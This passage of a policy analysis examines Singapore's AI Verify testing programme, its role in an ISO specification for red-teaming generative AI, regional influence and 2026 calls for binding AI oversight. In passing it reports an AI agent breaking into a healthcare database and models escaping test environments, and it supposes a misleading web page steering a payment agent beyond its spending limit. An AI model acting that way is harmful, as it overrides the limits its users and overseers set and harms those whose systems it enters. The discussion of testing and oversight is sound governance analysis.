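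Singapore's influence on other governments and standards bodies is easy to overstate. A government can cite Singapore's work without using it, and its rules can resemble Singapore's because both took ideas from the same source. An acknowledgement from the drafters, or distinctive wording that appeared in Singapore first, is better evidence of borrowing. The 2025 checklist contains distinctive borrowed wording, but Singapore borrowed it from NIST.

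### A specification for testing generative AI

On 20 April 2026, IMDA and EnterpriseSG announced that Singapore had "put forward" ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers how to test generative AI by benchmarking and red-teaming. They called it the first international standard of its kind. SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, was meeting in Singapore that week, and the hosts expected more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies.

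National standards bodies finished voting on the proposal on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, an entry in the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute (ISS). *Artificial intelligence*, the equivalent entry from the German standards institute (DIN), lists 12 September 2025 as the project's start date. In June 2026, ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, where a committee registers a new project, although a working group had prepared a draft.

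The document will also be a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, and approving one takes fewer rounds of voting than approving a full standard.

None of these catalogues lists the country that proposed the project or the person leading the work, so the evidence for Singapore's role is mainly its own announcement. The announcement is credible because Singapore made it as the committee responsible for the project was gathering in the city. Singapore said it had proposed the project but did not claim to be leading the drafting.

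BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. It lists Moonshot and Inspect, the British institute's equivalent, as examples of open-source testing tools. It doesn't mention AI Verify or the starter kit, although the April announcement described the standard as building on both.

The proposal is unlikely to have drawn on the finished starter kit, because voting closed about seven months before version 1.0 came out and two weeks before IMDA stopped taking comments on the first draft. The same officials may have put the same ideas into both documents, and the working group could have used the finished kit later. The proposal's main idea, that testers should combine benchmarks with red-teaming, is also not distinctively Singaporean. The proposal describes it as the normal practice of AI safety institutes and cites a Japanese guide to red-teaming.

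The citation of Moonshot is certain, but Singapore is the only source for the borrowing from AI Verify. Once the specification is published, anyone can compare it with the starter kit.

### What the specification would and would not settle

The proposal describes current testing methods as fragmented and aims to make results easier to reproduce and compare. That would address one of AI Verify's main weaknesses, its lack of comparable results.

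The specification would address only part of the problem, because the proposal rules out detailed numerical requirements, such as a minimum number of prompts. Suppose two firms test similar chatbots for harmful answers, and one gets 2 from 100 prompts while the other gets 20 from 1,000. Both report a failure rate of 2%, but the first chatbot's true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%, while the second's is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. A buyer would need to see the number of prompts to know how precise each result is. The specification will cover how to interpret and document results, so the drafters could at least tell testers to report that number.

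The scope is also limited to systems that take text and return text, so testers would need another method to test an agent's actions. It excludes attacks such as corrupting a model's training data.

Singapore has made a smaller contribution to ISO/IEC TR 24030, a technical report that collects examples of AI in use. EnterpriseSG says Singapore supplied real cases for it. These cases serve as examples and don't require anyone to do anything.

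### Tests that national institutes ran together

The proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 cites two joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, from November 2024 and February 2025. Singapore took part in both.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a trial run on Meta's Llama 3.1. It tested the model's academic knowledge, whether its answers went beyond a supplied text, and its performance in several languages. In the second, the institutes put harmful requests to two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English.

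Results like these depend on small choices of method. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Malay. It refuses 80, answers 12 with a warning, and answers 8 without one. An institute that counts answers with a warning as safe reports a failure rate of 8%, while one that doesn't reports 20%. Both figures are correct, but a government that compared them would think they came from different models. Institutes that test together have to notice such differences and agree on a rule.

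Singapore probably influences other governments more this way than by publishing a checklist, because their scientists have to work through the same problems. The ISO proposal shows how the experience can then reach a standards committee. However, Singapore shares the influence with the other institutes involved, and the exercises were research that did not commit any government to accept another's results.

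### South Korea's crosswalk and the others on NIST's list

Singapore's 2023 crosswalk could also have served as a model for other governments. South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which writes technical standards, published its own crosswalk to the AI RMF in December 2024.

NIST lists 12 crosswalks, three of which are dated earlier in 2023 than Singapore's first. One of the three came from BSA, a software industry group. Singapore was, however, the first foreign government to complete a crosswalk with the United States. Japan's AI safety institute followed in 2024 with a crosswalk comparing terms in April and one comparing concepts in September.

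South Korea could still have copied Singapore's design, but the two tables have little in common.

| | Singapore, October 2023 | South Korea, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail on the NIST side | 19 categories | 72 subcategories |
| Direction | From NIST to AI Verify | Both directions |
| Items with no counterpart | None shown | Marked as having no equivalent |
| Partial matches | Not marked | Some marked as a subset of a broader NIST item |

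The Korean table shows gaps more openly. TTA (2024) found no NIST equivalent for 4 of the 67 items in its guidebook, including one about collecting data with different kinds of device. It also found no match in the guidebook for 9 of the first 33 NIST subcategories. Two of these nine are about an organisation's risk tolerance, and another is about keeping an inventory of AI systems.

Singapore instead filled such gaps, sometimes by adding a checklist item, as it seems to have done for inventories, and sometimes by using a poor match, as it did for launch thresholds. A Korean company can see from TTA's table that it needs a separate document on risk tolerance, but a Singaporean company could easily miss the equivalent gap.

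TTA's introduction does not mention Singapore, and its table has a different design. The only link between the two tables is that one came after the other, so South Korea's is better seen as one of several crosswalks that governments and industry groups prepared for NIST's list. If anything, Singapore could learn from how TTA marks partial matches, which is close to what NIST's mapping guidance recommends.

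### Southeast Asia

Singapore's influence on its neighbours is easier to see, though much of it comes from work older than AI Verify. In February 2024, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics. Its four main components are internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. The 2020 edition of the governance framework that Singapore first launched at Davos has the same four components in the same order, which is good evidence that ASEAN borrowed from it. But that framework is a general guide to responsible AI, so the match does not show whether ASEAN countries use AI Verify's checks or tests.

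Singapore is well placed to add testing to the regional agenda. According to EnterpriseSG, Singapore leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance and is the lead member for AI in another group on standards for digital trade. During the SC 42 meeting, Singapore and the American standards institute ANSI also held a training workshop on AI standards for ASEAN members.

Singapore's plan for its year as ASEAN chair in 2027 is now more specific than Teo's general promise of alignment. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state for digital development, told Parliament on 4 November that Singapore wanted the region to adopt international standards and common testing tools for AI agents.

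The two parts of Lau's plan could reinforce each other. A neighbouring country, especially one that competes with Singapore for investment, might hesitate to adopt a Singaporean checklist but find it easier to adopt an ISO specification that Singapore had helped to write. Singapore would then have influence even if the final text never mentioned AI Verify. This is still only a plan, which ASEAN members would have to agree to, and the common tools might turn out to be something other than Moonshot.

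### Singapore's own regulators

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the regulator with the most visible connection to AI Verify, through Veritas. According to TechNode Global, the AI Verify Foundation was already integrating Veritas with AI Verify in 2024.

AI Verify incorporated content from the toolkit of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, and banks benefit from having both toolkits in the same software. The integration does not mean that MAS has decided to require AI Verify, or even to accept an AI Verify report as proof that a bank has managed its risks.

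MAS has continued to develop its own approach. It has issued guidelines for the financial sector on managing AI risk and intends to ask firms in 2027 what more they need on AI agents, according to the Business Times. Lau told Parliament that MAS was also developing Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime with financial institutions and AI firms. That system will verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through and keep records for auditors.

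A check at that moment can block a payment that exceeds the agent's authority, which AI Verify can't do. For example, a customer might allow an agent to spend up to S$500 on a flight, but a misleading web page might lead it to try to pay S$5,000, even if tests before launch had shown that it usually keeps to its limit. The two methods work well together, but a bank could use MAS's system without ever having used AI Verify.

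Other regulators may impose safeguards of their own. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (Tan, 2026) reported a parliamentary exchange on 7 October, after an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian healthcare database. Tan Kiat How, another senior minister of state, said that existing guidelines and regulations applied to AI agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. He said regulators were working with operators of critical infrastructure to assess what safeguards they needed, "whether voluntary or not".

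That last phrase leaves room for compulsory testing where a failure would do the most damage, such as in power or water supply, but it does not specify the tests. A regulator could use IMDA's starter kits, ask for a tester that the AI Verify Foundation has accredited, or write new requirements.

### Agreements with the companies that build or sell frontier models

AI Verify was designed for companies that build or use a particular application. In 2026, the government also sought closer involvement with frontier models, the most capable models, on which many applications depend.

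The immediate reason was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software and was available only to selected organisations. On 12 June, IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) described it as a way to explore access to frontier models for testing. IMDA and Microsoft will develop testing methods together, including for how safely models work in different languages, and exchange information on governance.

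Microsoft was an unusual choice for this purpose. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft was not a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but pointed out that it has its own model and offers other developers' models through its cloud service. Any paying customer can use those models, so the agreement will add much to Singapore's frontier testing only if it leads to earlier or deeper access than customers get.

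It is also weak evidence that Microsoft values AI Verify in particular. The company was already a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation, and it has signed similar agreements with the British and American institutes.

Anthropic signed its own memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry on 14 October, the day it opened an office in the country. The company promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models, and co-founder Ben Mann praised Singapore's "long track record of investment in model testing and evaluation". However, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's regional policy head said the same day that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models.

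If the Singapore AI Safety Institute finds a dangerous weakness in a model before its release, the developer can fix the model or delay the release. By a month after release, attackers may already be using the weakness.

Singapore also has a financial interest in Anthropic. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in the company in 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. There is no sign that these investments have affected any evaluation, but publishing the results would make it easier for outsiders to trust them.

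### From self-assessment to calls for binding oversight

In September 2026, ministers began to describe a much stricter system than the one Singapore had built. On 17 September, Josephine Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations cover everything from making an aircraft to managing an airport. She wrote that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). She listed AI Verify, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Singapore Consensus among the country's contributions.

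AI Verify lacks the mandatory controls that aviation has. A company that uses it can do the equivalent of choosing its own safety threshold, declining an inspection and flying an aircraft that a regulator has grounded, none of which an airline is allowed to do.

Nine days later, Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, spoke at the UN General Assembly. Garekar reported that he urged countries to "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". This was more cautious than proposing a convention, which is how news reports described the speech. A framework convention sets out broad principles, creates institutions and leaves most detailed rules for later, as the UN's climate convention did. Balakrishnan also suggested an international body to set common technical standards for AI, and called for rigorous testing before deployment. He thought it was too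 late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the United States and China and the money at stake.

Singapore went further that week by joining a declaration led by Finland and Norway. The declaration, whose signatories include more than 20 countries and the European Union, calls for binding international government oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation. Joining it is the clearest departure from Singapore's earlier approach, since AI Verify is a form of self-assessment.

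Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for an independent global body that could audit AI systems and tighten requirements over time, according to *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (Zaidi, 2026). Later, at an online leaders' meeting that Norway and Finland hosted on 28 October, he proposed a pilot on reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. These requests closely resemble what Balakrishnan and Wong had proposed. But Turkey's president had also called for a common legal framework at the General Assembly,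 and Guterres was speaking at the end of a summit in Barbados where participants had made their own proposals. Singapore was one of several governments seeking similar measures, so the resemblance is not enough to establish how much its contribution mattered.

### Did voluntary testing prepare the ground for rules?

Supporters of Singapore's approach can argue that 2026 went according to plan. The government said in 2023 that tools and standards had to come before regulation, and by 2026 it had test methods, a small group of accredited testers and a specification under way at ISO. A future law could require a hospital to hire an accredited firm, have it follow ISO/IEC 42119-8 and send the results to a regulator. Without the earlier work, officials would have to create each of these parts while writing the law.

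Critics can respond that voluntary testing has been tried and wasn't enough. Few companies have publicly described using AI Verify, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus blamed weak market incentives for the failure to adopt known safety measures. Singapore also signed a declaration against corporate self-regulation, which looks like an admission that the critics were right.

The critics have a strong case about frontier models, but it is little evidence of how well AI Verify did what it was designed to do. The events that alarmed governments in 2026 included models escaping from test environments and breaking into other organisations' systems. A bank could not have prevented these events by completing a better checklist for its chatbot. The people who could have prevented them worked at a few foreign companies over which Singapore has little power. This also explains why Singapore wants an international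 body to oversee those companies while it relies mostly on existing rules at home.

For the same reason, AI Verify deserves little credit for the calls for binding oversight. The other signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian declaration took that position without Singapore's experience of running a voluntary scheme. The frontier incidents explain the timing of the calls better than any lesson from AI Verify does.

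The argument that voluntary testing prepares for regulation is more convincing for ordinary applications, such as a hospital's report summariser or a lender's credit model. Singapore has useful methods for these and people who know how to apply them, though no thresholds yet. The first real evidence may come from the regulators of critical infrastructure. If they tell operators to use the starter kits or accredited testers, voluntary testing will have saved the regulators work, but if they write their own tests from scratch, it will be hard to argue that AI Verify was useful preparation.
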